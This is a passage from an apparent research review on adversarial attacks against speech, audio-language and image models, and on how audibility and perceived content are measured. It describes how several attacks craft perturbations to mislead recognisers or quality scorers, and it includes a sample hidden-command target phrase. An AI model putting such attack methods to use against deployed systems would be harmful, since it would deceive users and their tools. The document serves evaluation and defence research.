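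Learned scores become less reliable when an attack optimises them directly. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2026) attacked programs that remove noise from speech. When they tried using learned quality scores to measure the damage to the output, the search produced noise that fooled the scoring network. An attacker who minimised DPAM's distance to hide a perturbation could likewise find changes that people hear but DPAM scores as small.

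### Attacked music

In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) compared a range of metrics with listeners' judgements. They cut ten-second clips from 1,000 tracks and altered them in six ways: two kinds of broadband noise, noise in a single Bark band, a pitch shift of up to five semitones, a speed change of up to 20%, and a smaller difference between loud and soft passages. This gave 18,000 altered clips. The listeners were 200 volunteers, 50 of whom had a musical background, and they used their own headphones.

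Listeners rated each altered clip's similarity to the original on a five-point scale. In 45,000 trials, they also heard two altered versions of a clip and chose the one closer to the original. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with these choices. The correlation is 1 if the metric and the listeners put the clips in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Metric | Rank correlation with choices |
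|---|---|
| CDPAM | 0.22 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q, a model of human hearing | 0.31 |
| Log-spectral distance | 0.32 |
| Fréchet audio distance, using the sound network VGGish | 0.33 |
| Fréchet audio distance, using the music network MERT | 0.44 |
| MERT with a simple trained add-on | 0.55 |
| PAMT, the model of Liu and colleagues | 0.65 |

The Fréchet audio distance compares an existing network's activations for the original and the altered music. It worked best with MERT, which was trained on music. CDPAM, which was trained on speech, did slightly worse than the plain signal-to-noise ratio. For the five-point ratings, the correlations were even lower, from 0.18 for the signal-to-noise ratio to 0.35 for the MERT-based distance.

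PAMT gained 0.21 over the best existing metric. It leaves MERT unchanged and adds a network on top, trained to keep the original and altered versions of a clip close together and different clips apart. During training, the network also receives the settings of each alteration, such as the size of the pitch shift. The simpler add-on produced about half of the gain. The test clips had the same six kinds of alteration as the training clips, so PAMT's score of 0.65 doesn't measure how well it would rank clips altered in other ways.

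The six alterations imitate attacks, but unlike the attacks on DeepSpeech or Whisper, they were not computed from a model's responses. The signal-to-noise ratio is also an especially poor measure for two of them. If the music runs slightly faster, its waveform soon stops lining up with the original, and the ratio falls to around −3 dB, as it does for two unrelated recordings, even though some listeners would barely notice the change. A pitch shift has much the same effect. The signal-to-noise ratio may therefore do better than 0.26 when the only change is an added perturbation.

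### An image metric on sound

Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SOUNDBREAK*, attacked models that answer questions about videos. They changed only the soundtrack, and used LPIPS, a learned metric for images, to measure how audible the changes were. They first turned the original and altered soundtracks into spectrograms, which are pictures with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing loudness. LPIPS then ran both pictures through an image-recognition network and compared the activations, much as DPAM does.

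Their most effective single method made the model give a wrong answer to 89% of the questions it had got right, with an LPIPS of 0.08, which they count as low distortion. But their other measure, a signal-to-noise ratio unaffected by overall volume, was −1.77 dB, which means the perturbation had 1.5 times the power of the original. Among the attacks with a positive ratio, the most effective made 56% of the answers wrong at 0.33 dB. That ratio is close to that of the cello clip in which about half the listeners noticed something abnormal.

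The study had no listeners, so it can't show which of the two measures is misleading. The signal-to-noise ratio exaggerates some changes, as the speed example shows. Still, people seem unlikely to overlook an added sound as strong as the original. There is also no particular reason to expect an image network to weigh differences as the ear does. Moving a spectrogram slightly upwards barely changes the picture, but a listener may hear the music in a different key.

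### Who is listening, and on what

A listening test avoids all these problems, but its result holds only for the people and equipment tested. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* that nobody can verify that a perturbation is imperceptible in general, because audibility varies with training, volume, headphones, hearing and background noise. When they listened to their own samples on fixed equipment, they found that volume and concentration affected what they could hear.

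One study trained online workers briefly by playing them six clips with the correct ratings, including clean speech and two kinds of attack. The workers then rated 30 more clips as normal, abnormal or unsure for a system that identifies speakers by voice. Of 150 people, 119 passed the checks. They rated an existing attack that hides commands in songs as abnormal in 93.7% of cases, although its designers had worked hard to keep the changes small. They also rated recordings with natural noise but no attack as abnormal in 46.2% of cases.

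This is weaker evidence that people can hear perturbations than it seems, because a song is an odd thing to play to a voice-identification system, and people could reject the clip for that reason alone. The training helped much less with perturbations of ordinary speech. At the smaller of two perturbation budgets, people rated two of the three attacks as normal almost as often as the cleanest recordings, within five percentage points. Even at a budget a hundred times larger, they rated one attack as normal slightly more often than naturally noisy speech. They could presumably hear that attack's perturbation, but it sounded like a bad phone line.

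Professionals don't always do better. Schwarzer and colleagues gave ABX trials to 15 audio and multimedia researchers, using perturbations that stayed at least 12 dB below the usual masking thresholds. The average score was 59%, which their analysis could not distinguish from guessing. Corrected for guessing, that score corresponds to hearing the difference in 18% of the trials. Scores varied a lot between people and clips. Schwarzer and colleagues recommended headphones but did not enforce their use.

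Equipment and age, which already made a difference with Laurel and Yanny, could matter even more for perturbations that lie entirely at high frequencies.

A group that averages near 50% can also include a few people who hear the perturbation reliably. The 15 researchers had 12 trials each. If all of them had been guessing, about one would still have got nine or more right, so 12 trials are too few to distinguish someone who can hear the perturbation from someone who guessed well.

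Vadillo says in the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning* (2021) that different types of audio will probably need different metrics. A metric for speech would at least need to be tested on computed perturbations at many strengths, with enough trials per listener to report a threshold for each person.

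## Measuring which message is heard

Even a perfect measure of how audible a change is would not locate the perceptual boundary, where people start to hear a different message. Adding loud rain to a recording of "she took the pill" changes the waveform enormously and is obvious to listeners, but they still hear the sentence. Changing the "p" to a "b" affects less than a tenth of a second of sound and leaves the recording closer to the original than the rain does, but it crosses the boundary because people now hear "she took the bill".

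Finding the boundary requires measuring both how much of the original message remains and how much of the target message has appeared, because neither amount can be worked out from the other.

| Original heard | Target heard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | An ordinary attack on a recogniser |
| Yes | Yes | A second voice mixed in quietly |
| No | No | Speech buried in noise |
| No | Yes | A recording past the perceptual boundary |

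As the perturbation grows, the share of people reporting the original message and the share reporting the target each follow their own psychometric function. Suppose the share reporting the original falls to 50% at step 5 and the share reporting the target reaches 50% at step 9. Between those steps, neither message is reported by most people. If the target instead reaches 50% at step 3 and the original falls to 50% at step 8, both shares are above half between those steps, so some people must be hearing both messages.

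### PESQ and STOI

Papers on attacks often report two standard scores, one for quality and one for intelligibility.

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) predicts how people would rate the quality of a phone call. It lines up the clean and altered recordings in time and loudness, converts both to an approximation of what the ear registers, and adds up the audible disturbances. The raw score runs from −0.5 to 4.5, though *Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning. The Case of Speaker Isolation* (2024) notes that values below 1 are very rare. Later versions convert it to the usual five-point rating scale. *Navigating PESQ* (Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets, 2025) found that two versions can differ by as much as 1.86 on the same recording, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it. The International Telecommunication Union withdrew PESQ in 2018 in favour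 of a successor, but researchers still use it widely.

STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) compares how the loudness of the two recordings rises and falls. Kolbæk, Tan and Jensen (2018), in *On the Relationship Between Short-Time Objective Intelligibility...*, give a slightly simplified form:

$$\text{STOI} \approx \frac{1}{JS}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{m=1}^{S}\rho\big(a_{j,m},\,\hat a_{j,m}\big).$$

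Here J is the number of frequency bands (15, centred between 150 Hz and about 3.8 kHz) and S is the number of overlapping segments, each 384 milliseconds long. The lists a and â each hold 30 values, which are one band's amplitudes over one segment in the clean and the altered recording, and ρ is their correlation. For example, with only three values, if the clean amplitudes are 1, 2, 3, the correlation is 1 when the altered amplitudes are 3, 4, 5 and −1 when they are 3, 2, 1. The score can therefore lie between −1 and 1, although in practice people treat it as running from 0 to 1.

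*TransferBreaker*, from October 2026, uses these scores in a way typical of attack papers. For about four hours of attacked Polish speech at a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 dB, it reports a STOI of 0.97, which it interprets as near-perfect intelligibility, and a PESQ of 3.0, which it interprets as fair to good quality. It attributes the lost quality to the hiss between words. This is plausible, since weak steady noise barely affects how the speech rises and falls in loudness.

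Both scores compare the altered recording with the clean original, without using the target message. This doesn't matter for *TransferBreaker*, whose attack has no target. In a targeted attack, a fall in STOI from 0.97 to 0.4 would show that the original speech had become less intelligible, but the altered recording could contain the target message or just static.

Replacing the original with a recording of the target wouldn't help much, because STOI compares the recordings moment by moment. A second speaker who said the target perfectly but a little more slowly would get a poor score.

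STOI can also miss a change of meaning. If a "p" becomes a "b" in a three-second sentence and the change lasts 80 milliseconds, about 18% of the segments contain some of it. If the correlation in those segments drops from 1 to 0.8, the overall score is still 0.96. *French Listening Tests for the Assessment of Intelligibility, Quality, and Identity* (2025) found that STOI also did not capture which consonants were harder for real listeners to recognise within the same recording condition.

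### Asking about words and noise separately

*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, from November 2026, has a more useful listening test. A speech tokenizer turns sound into the units that a language model works with, and the study's attack, T-SemAttack, is designed to corrupt those units. Twenty volunteers compared attacked recordings with the originals and rated audio quality, content and voice separately from 0 to 5. The table also gives the average word error rate of nine recognisers on the larger English collection that the test recordings came from.

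| Attack | Quality | Content | Voice | Recognisers' word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E-VGuard | 2.67 | 4.29 | 3.98 | 23% |
| AudioShield | 2.63 | 3.32 | 1.66 | 53% |
| T-SemAttack | 3.01 | 4.32 | 3.87 | 82% |

The first two attacks sound about equally bad, but AudioShield's content rating is almost a full point lower, a difference that a quality rating alone would not show. T-SemAttack causes by far the most recognition errors but has the highest content rating, just above E2E-VGuard's.

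The content ratings are probably too generous, because the volunteers had the correct text in front of them. The test also used only four sentences per attack. The ratings measure only how well a recording matches its original text, so a listener who heard every original word and a faint second message could still give the recording a 5.

Conversely, speech can have good quality but the wrong words. *PASE* (2025) covers programs that rebuild clean speech from noisy recordings. One of them, LLaSE-G1, scored high on automatic quality measures but had a word error rate of 36.58% because it filled in speech that nobody said.

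### Scoring one transcript twice

The most direct way to measure which message people hear is to have them write down what they hear, then score each transcript against both messages. For example, the original "without the dataset the article is useless" and the target "okay google browse to evil dot com" have seven words each. If a listener writes "without the data the google is evil", the transcript contains four of the original's words and two of the target's.

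| Score | Against the original | Against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 43% | 100% |
| Words found in the right order | 4 of 7 (57%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |

Three of the listener's words differ from the original, so the word error rate is 3/7. Against the target it is 100%, although the listener wrote two of the target's words, "google" and "evil". The word error rate counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Keeping "google" and "evil" takes eight of these edits and replacing all seven words takes seven, so the listener gets the same score as someone who wrote seven unrelated words.

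The second row uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. *CHiME-9 ECHI* (2026), a competition for systems that help people with hearing loss follow conversations, scored its listening test this way. Its recordings could contain several talkers, and the organisers didn't want to penalise listeners for also writing down another talker's words.

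This method does not penalize extra words, so people who write more will match more of any phrase by luck. Common words such as "the" also produce matches if both messages contain them. A simple control is to score every transcript against a decoy as well, such as the target of a different recording. If listeners match 29% of the target and 25% of the decoy, they have probably heard very little of the target.

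### Partly correct words

If the target is "milk" and a listener writes "silk", a word score counts a plain error, although three of the four phonemes are right. *A Data-Driven Investigation of Noise-Adaptive Utterance Generation with Linguistic Modification* (2022) converts the intended and the perceived sentence to phonemes and computes

$$\text{recognition rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of phoneme edits}}{\text{number of phonemes in the intended sentence}},$$

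which gives 0.75 for "silk".

Here every edit counts the same, although some phonemes sound much more alike than others. *Transparent pronunciation scoring using articulatorily weighted phoneme edit distance* (2019) describes one remedy, which is to make a substitution count for less when the mouth produces the two sounds in similar ways. But the result depends on how many features one lists for each sound. *Multi-Modal Citizen Science* (2019) used 4 features for vowels and 15 for consonants, so a difference in one feature counted as 0.25 in a vowel but only 0.067 in a consonant.

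Penalties for swapping sounds are better based on the mistakes people make. The more often people confuse two consonants, the smaller the penalty for swapping them should be. *Metric Learning for Phoneme Perception* (2018) uses data from a 1955 experiment by Miller and Nicely, who played 16 English consonants in white noise and counted how often people mistook each one for another.

Confusions between similar sounds also make some answers weaker evidence that the attack had an effect. If the original is "pill", the target is "bill", and people often mistake "p" for "b" in noise, a listener who writes "bill" may have made an ordinary mistake. The experiment therefore needs a version with random noise of the same strength as the attack, to show how often people write "bill" without it.

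Some researchers have a recogniser transcribe the phonemes instead of a person. *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025) describes a competition that uses a score based on these phonemes to catch invented speech. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) cautions that the score measures agreement between recognised phonemes and doesn't fully measure whether the content survived. For ordinary recordings, a good recogniser can still be a fair substitute for a listener. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, found that modern recognisers trained on large amounts of noisy speech track human word errors better than simpler ones do. In an attack, however, the perturbation is meant to mislead the recogniser, so its transcript can't establish what people hear.

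### Distance inside a speech model

The remaining candidate measure uses the network's internal values instead of its transcript. As a network such as Whisper processes a recording, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every short stretch of sound. These lists should be similar for two recordings that contain the same words, even when the recordings sound different.

Behringer and Brendel (2026), in *Objective Intelligibility Prediction Using Distance Metrics on Speech Foundation Model Representations*, tested how well such distances predict the share of words that listeners get right. They used noisy, compressed and cleaned-up speech in English and Mandarin. Their most reliable distance was the Fréchet audio distance, which compares the average and the spread of the lists. For a single number per stretch, it would be

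$$\text{FAD}^2 = (\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2,$$

so averages of 0 and 3 with spreads of 1 and 2 give 9 + 1 = 10.

Listeners tended to get fewer words right when the distance was larger. With the largest Whisper model, the correlation between the distance and listeners' scores was −0.68 in English and −0.73 in Mandarin. The character error rate of Whisper's transcripts predicted the scores about as well, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.66. The strength of the correlation depends heavily on the network. In a comparison of smaller models using a simpler distance, Whisper reached −0.56 in English, while a version of wav2vec 2.0 not trained to transcribe showed practically no correlation.

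For an adversarial example, one could measure the distance to a recording of the original message and the distance to a recording of the target. The correlations above may not carry over, because those recordings each contained only one message, of varying intelligibility. The averages and spreads also ignore the order of the stretches, so they reflect word order only to the extent that Whisper has already encoded it in the numbers.

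### Scores that an attack can move

Behringer and Brendel point out that a program can compute the slopes of these distances and use them to train other speech systems. An attacker can use the same slopes.

T-SemAttack does almost exactly this. It searches for a perturbation that makes the clean and altered recordings look different inside several networks, including Whisper's encoder and another speech network, HuBERT. In HuBERT, the similarity between the two recordings is 0.881 at the input layer and only 0.079 at the last. Volunteers still gave attacked recordings 4.32 out of 5 for content, although almost none of the original content is left when judged by that last layer. Merely shifting the perturbation in time made it nearly harmless, reducing HuBERT's word error rate from 192.84% to 13.92%.

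A perturbation could also bring a recording closer to the target inside Whisper without adding anything that people would recognise as the target. Ordinary attacks already bring Whisper's output closer to the target in this way. If the search for a perturbation uses a distance in Whisper, reporting the same distance afterwards only confirms that the search worked. Measuring the distance in another network is safer but doesn't solve the problem, because T-SemAttack also made recognisers not used in the search get 20% to 64% of words wrong on one English dataset.

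*Attacking UTMOS* shows how far a network's score can differ from human judgement. UTMOS predicts how people would rate the quality of a recording on a scale from 1 to 5. One attack ruined recordings but left their UTMOS scores high. When it worked directly on the waveform, its first step added strong white noise, and the score fell sharply. Later steps adjusted the noise until the UTMOS score was high again, although the PESQ score remained low. The study checked these recordings only with PESQ and by informal listening.

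The other attack tried to lower the UTMOS score while keeping the recording pleasant to listen to, and this time 14 people rated the results. The search altered either the waveform or the internal codes of EnCodec, a program that compresses audio. (A third variant, which altered spectrograms, did worse.)

| Recording | UTMOS | PESQ | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.30 | 4.50 | 4.46 |
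| Random noise | 2.51 | 1.32 | 2.01 |
| Waveform attack, mild | 3.12 | 3.58 | 3.61 |
| Waveform attack, strong | 1.50 | 2.35 | 2.69 |
| EnCodec attack, mild | 2.01 | 3.41 | 3.50 |
| EnCodec attack, strong | 1.36 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Listeners much preferred the mild EnCodec attack to random noise, but UTMOS scored the noise higher. The attack didn't fully succeed, because people rated every attacked version clearly below the original. UTMOS measures quality rather than words, so the experiment is only an analogy for attacking a content score. The search for an attack would work the same way, though.

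PESQ agreed closely with the listeners here, with a correlation of 0.90 for individual recordings. It is a fixed formula rather than a neural network, but its score can still be raised without making speech sound better. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a program that removes noise from speech. Training that strongly rewarded PESQ raised the PESQ score from 2.91 to 3.73, but 12 audio experts liked that version least and the version trained without the reward best. PESQ worked as a check on UTMOS because the attack wasn't optimising PESQ.

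### Reporting a boundary experiment

For each perturbation strength, a report should state how often listeners heard the original message and how often they heard the target message. It should give these rates for each listener as well as on average, because an average can hide differences between listeners.

A study needs to describe its listening test, since free transcription and forced choice can give very different answers for the same recording. According to *Multimodal Target Speaker Extraction* (2026), reports of listening tests should specify the protocol, the listeners, the playback conditions and the rating criteria. To judge which message people heard, readers also need to know whether the listeners had seen either message beforehand and how often they could replay the clip.

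When no listener hears the target message, testing more people gives stronger evidence that it is rarely heard. If none of 25 people hear it, the true rate could still be as high as 11% (at 95% confidence). If none of 300 do, the upper limit falls to 1%. Repeated answers from the same person provide less evidence than answers from new people.

Finally, every perturbation needs a baseline with the same energy. If t is a recording of someone saying the target, padded or trimmed to the length of the clip, the baseline is

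$$x + g\,t, \qquad g = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|t\|_2},$$

which has the same signal-to-noise ratio as x + δ. If people hear the target more often in the baseline, the computed perturbation is a worse way of delivering it than a quiet voice. At 27 dB, though, a real voice would be several decibels fainter than the faintest one that Thomas and colleagues' listeners could half follow, so people would probably miss it too. In Yakura and Sakuma's cello clip, a voice with the energy of the perturbation would have been about as strong as the cello, and listeners could hardly have missed it.

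## Whether people see the target in images altered with ordinary networks

Researchers have tested people's guesses about altered pictures much more thoroughly than their guesses about altered speech. The tests below used pictures altered with ordinary networks, which learn only from unaltered pictures.

### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

An attacker can compute slopes for a network but not for a brain, so Elsayed and colleagues relied on transfer. A perturbation computed for one network often causes errors in others too, especially if the attacker computes it against several networks at once. They computed theirs against ten, in the hope that it would also affect human vision. They also gave each network an extra first layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't depend on details people can't see.

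The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale, which is enough for people to notice on the screen.

The 38 participants worked in sessions that each offered only two answers: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns. With longer viewing, people would have got nearly everything right, and a small effect would not have been visible in the results.

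A perturbation might cause mistakes just by lowering a picture's quality. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept the amount and kind of noise the same. In two networks reserved for testing, the flipped perturbation changed the answer on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright one fooled them 57% to 89% of the time.

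People made more mistakes with the upright perturbation. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put the difference in error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval). Their team overlaps heavily with the earlier one and includes Elsayed.

The control has a weakness, because flipping the perturbation also shifts it relative to the object. An upright perturbation can blur the edge of a dog's ear, while the flipped one puts the same noise on the grass. People could then make more mistakes because the dog is harder to see, even if it looks no more like a cat. A later test supports this suspicion. With no time limit, 50 people still made more errors with the upright perturbation (13.5%) than with the flipped one (8.9%), and Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden detail may explain part of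 the original effect.

Another part of the experiment avoids the problem by showing people a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed toward either "dog" or "cat", and having them choose between those two answers. Making the aeroplane harder to see would give people no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". People chose the target more than half the time in all three groups of pictures, and most often with spiders and snakes. The perturbations in this part were slightly stronger, at 40 levels.

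### Pairs of pictures without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the perturbations much smaller, limiting them to at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. People saw two altered versions of one picture side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions showed the same object, so recognising it didn't help them answer.

They ran three versions of this test, each with almost 400 people recruited online. The table gives the 95% interval for how far above 50% people's choices were, averaged over the four perturbation sizes.

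| The two versions of the picture | Above 50% by | Possible other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 3 to 5 points | One perturbation sharpens the picture and the other blurs it |
| Another object pushed toward "cat", and the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points | One version looks more distorted |
| Another object pushed toward "cat", and the same object pushed toward "truck" | 5 to 7 points | People may interpret such an odd question in different ways |

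The "cat" and "truck" test is the most convincing. People were asked to choose the more cat-like version of a picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others. Their answers for the same pair of pictures changed with the question, so they weren't just choosing the sharper or the more distorted version. The equivalent experiment on sentences, which is missing, would use two equally strong perturbations of one recording, each aimed at a different phrase.

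The bias grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was reliable even at 2 levels, where people chose the target version 52% of the time. A network not used in the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. Some of the gap probably comes from inattentive people, whose random clicking pulls the average toward 50%. Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor and attribute most of the gap to real differences between people and networks.

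These perturbations were also sturdier than the most fragile kind, because the attack worked against six networks at once and had to survive random rotation, resizing and shifting of the picture, much as an attack on speech can be made to survive echo. The blurring layer seems to matter less. Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliably strong benefit from it, although Elsayed and colleagues had suspected it was important after looking at a single example.

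The type of network did make a difference. In a further test, people compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, and self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of a picture to each other. They more often chose the self-attention perturbations as more target-like. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the difference in edges (0.16). Training may matter too. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier experiments on small images in which people tended to agree with robust networks when these disagreed with ordinary ones.

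### Why 52% doesn't mean seeing a cat

In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a summary for a general audience, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that neither picture in such a pair looks anything like a cat. People typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures, the participants made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels.

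A simple model shows how a reliable bias can exist without anyone seeing the target. Suppose a picture gives a viewer an impression of "cat-likeness" that varies randomly from one viewing to the next, with a standard deviation of 1. If the perturbation raises the average impression by Δ, and the viewer picks whichever picture seems more cat-like, the chance of picking the perturbed one is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

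where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A result of 52% corresponds to a Δ of about 0.07.

Suppose the picture shows an omelette, and a viewer calls something a cat only if the impression is at least 3 above the omelette's average. The viewer will say "cat" 0.13% of the time without the perturbation and 0.17% of the time with it. The 3 is only an illustration, but both rates would be low with any high threshold. The forced choice detects a tiny difference between two pictures that both look very little like a cat.

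An experiment needs about 4,900 answers for an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 52%, compared with about 800 for a rate of 55%. A small listening test that finds no bias therefore can't rule out one this small in sound.

A forced choice could still provide evidence that people see the target if the rate approached 100% and people also named the target without being given options. No result in these experiments comes close to that. The largest perturbations in the untimed pairs changed each pixel by 16 levels out of 255, so we can't tell from these results what people would see if the same perturbations were much larger.

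### Guessing the machine's label

A fooling image is a pattern that a network confidently labels as some object, although people see no such object in it. Like a hidden voice command, it has no original message to distract people from the target. If ordinary networks recognise objects by any features people can see, people should notice those features most easily in fooling images.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. The first pictures were 48 patterns that another group had made for the network AlexNet. That group used an evolutionary program, which repeatedly changes patterns and keeps those that raise the network's confidence. People chose the network's label over a random one 74% of the time. Firestone later used a similar approach with Lepori to study hidden voice commands.

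Seven more experiments varied the pictures and the answers. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who did better than chance, which was often around 90%. The average scores in the table come from a reanalysis in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020). The last column uses the same correction for guessing as the table of listening experiments.

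| Pictures | Choices | Agreement with network | Chance | Share known, if people guessed the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Fooling patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Fooling patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Fooling patterns, with the question "What is this?" | 48 labels | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
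| Coloured static | 8 pictures for one label | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 digits, without the original | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in the corner | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

Only the last three rows involve an original object. The digits are the closest match to a perturbed sentence, because the change lies on or around the original and people had to say what else the digit could be. They gave the weakest result, although the attack sometimes changed up to 14% of the pixels. The corner patches gave a much stronger result, but the researchers who made them had noticed that the patches sometimes looked like miniature versions of the target. Someone who recognises a tiny milk can next to a train has seen a second picture,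 much as a listener can follow a quiet second voice.

Zhou and Firestone think people probably couldn't have identified the targets easily without some idea of the possible labels, and they doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in the famous panda picture. They distinguish looking *like* something from appearing *to be* it. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A network can't make this distinction because it must pick the best label from its list.

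### Where the agreement disappears

Dujmović and colleagues object first to counting people who score above chance. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that rule, 45% of people would count as agreeing even if everyone guessed at random. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half or more of the pictures.

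The agreement also came from a minority of the pictures. One picture labelled "chainlink fence" looked like a chainlink fence. Others had a suitable colour or shape, such as the repeated rectangles of a "computer keyboard", but those features fit many other labels too. For 21 of the 48 pictures, people agreed with the network no more often than expected by chance.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, people saw ten of the patterns and chose from four labels for each, so guessing would match the network's answer 25% of the time. When the other three labels were random, people matched the network 49.8% of the time. When the researchers picked other labels that also fitted the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, AlexNet labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and people had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".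 The network, which had 1,000 labels to choose from, was more than 99% confident.

The second experiment used random wrong answers but different pictures. Other people had chosen the best and the worst of five fooling images for each label. Agreement was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident about both.

The third compared four kinds of fooling image. With ten possible answers, the agreement expected from guessing was 10%. Agreement reached 26% for patterns made to fool networks trained on photographs, but was close to 10% for those made to fool networks trained on handwritten digits.

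For the fourth, Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and used a network's gradients to adjust them until the network classified the image as the target with more than 99% confidence. People then saw three of these pictures and chose the one that matched a label. They did no better than chance, and no single picture scored significantly above chance. This result is particularly relevant because attacks on speech use gradients in the same way.

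The last experiment used 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike, since features shared by many networks might also be the ones people use. People still scored slightly below chance when the wrong answers were tempting ones, based on what other people had called the patterns when asked to name them freely. They did much better when the wrong answers were random.

When the wrong answers are random, people can pick the target just by noticing that something is orange, but tempting wrong answers can hide the fact that a picture contains some information about its target. Random answers are fair for testing whether a picture contains anything connected with its target, and by that test Zhou and Firestone's result holds for many pictures. For people to come to see the target, though, it has to match the picture better than anything else the picture resembles, and here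 Dujmović and colleagues have the stronger case. They also showed that a network can assign a target almost full confidence even when people find nothing in the picture connected with it.

This is consistent with the small biases in the paired pictures. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge the effect that Elsayed and colleagues found, but stress how small it is. Each of their own static pictures targeted a single network, whereas the paired pictures had to fool six networks and keep fooling them after changes in size and position. Those extra requirements may push an attack toward patterns that people can use, but none of these studies varied the requirements systematically with human viewers.

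### Shapes in averaged perturbations

One way to look for patterns that many networks share is to average their perturbations. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suggest that a single perturbation contains recognisable shapes, but that each network adds its own noise and leaves out parts of the shape. They attacked 270 networks with ten slightly noisy copies of each picture and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations:

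$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{2700}\sum_{k=1}^{270}\sum_{r=1}^{10} \delta_k(x + \eta_{k,r}).$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the perturbation computed for network k, and $\eta_{k,r}$ is the random noise added to copy r of the picture x.

Averaging keeps what the perturbations have in common and reduces the rest. Suppose each one contains the same shape with a strength of 1 and independent noise with a strength of 10. Averaging 2,700 of them leaves the shape at 1 but divides the noise by √2,700, or about 52, to give 0.19. The real improvement is probably smaller, because ten perturbations from the same network share features specific to that network.

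The team averaged perturbations for 200 pictures from 20 classes and showed people the averages without the pictures. Twelve people judged each group of 50 averages, choosing from the 20 class names. With the highest and lowest scores in each group left out, they were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A network not used in the averaging correctly classified 56.0% of the averages, but only 5.5% of perturbations computed from a single network.

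The 80.7% is how often people identified the *original* object, so it doesn't measure whether they saw a target. Untargeted attacks like these work largely by weakening the object already in the photograph, so the average looks like a faint negative of that object. People who recognised a shark in the average were recognising the shark from the original photograph.

Menn and colleagues report signs of the target in targeted attacks, but they give only examples and did not test them on people. When they altered an image of a Siamese cat toward "tiger", its fur turned more orange and its stripes became stronger. A hen altered toward "cock" got a larger, redder crest. They deliberately chose similar animals because a car, for example, can be made to look more like a snake in many ways, so different networks make different changes, which tend to cancel when averaged.

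The averaged perturbations cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2% at a strength of 2% of the brightness range, or about 5 levels out of 255. But a shape that is clear when a perturbation is shown alone can be nearly invisible when it is added to the original image. Menn and colleagues rescaled the brightness of the perturbations to show them to people. Stretching ±5 levels to fill the whole scale makes the pattern about 25 times stronger than it is in the attacked image.

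Suppose a shark differs from the water around it by 100 levels. Adding a negative of the shark with a strength of 5 reduces the difference to 95, so the viewer sees a very slightly paler shark. A tiger's stripes added to a cat at the same strength would have to stand out against fur that may vary by much more than 5 levels from one hair to the next. The averaged picture has neither problem, because it no longer contains the original image and its contrast has been increased.

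## Images altered with robust networks

A single perturbation from a robust network can contain a plainly visible target, and people often name that target when they look at the altered picture. Menn and colleagues had to average 2,700 perturbations from ordinary networks before clear shapes emerged.

### Training on attacked pictures

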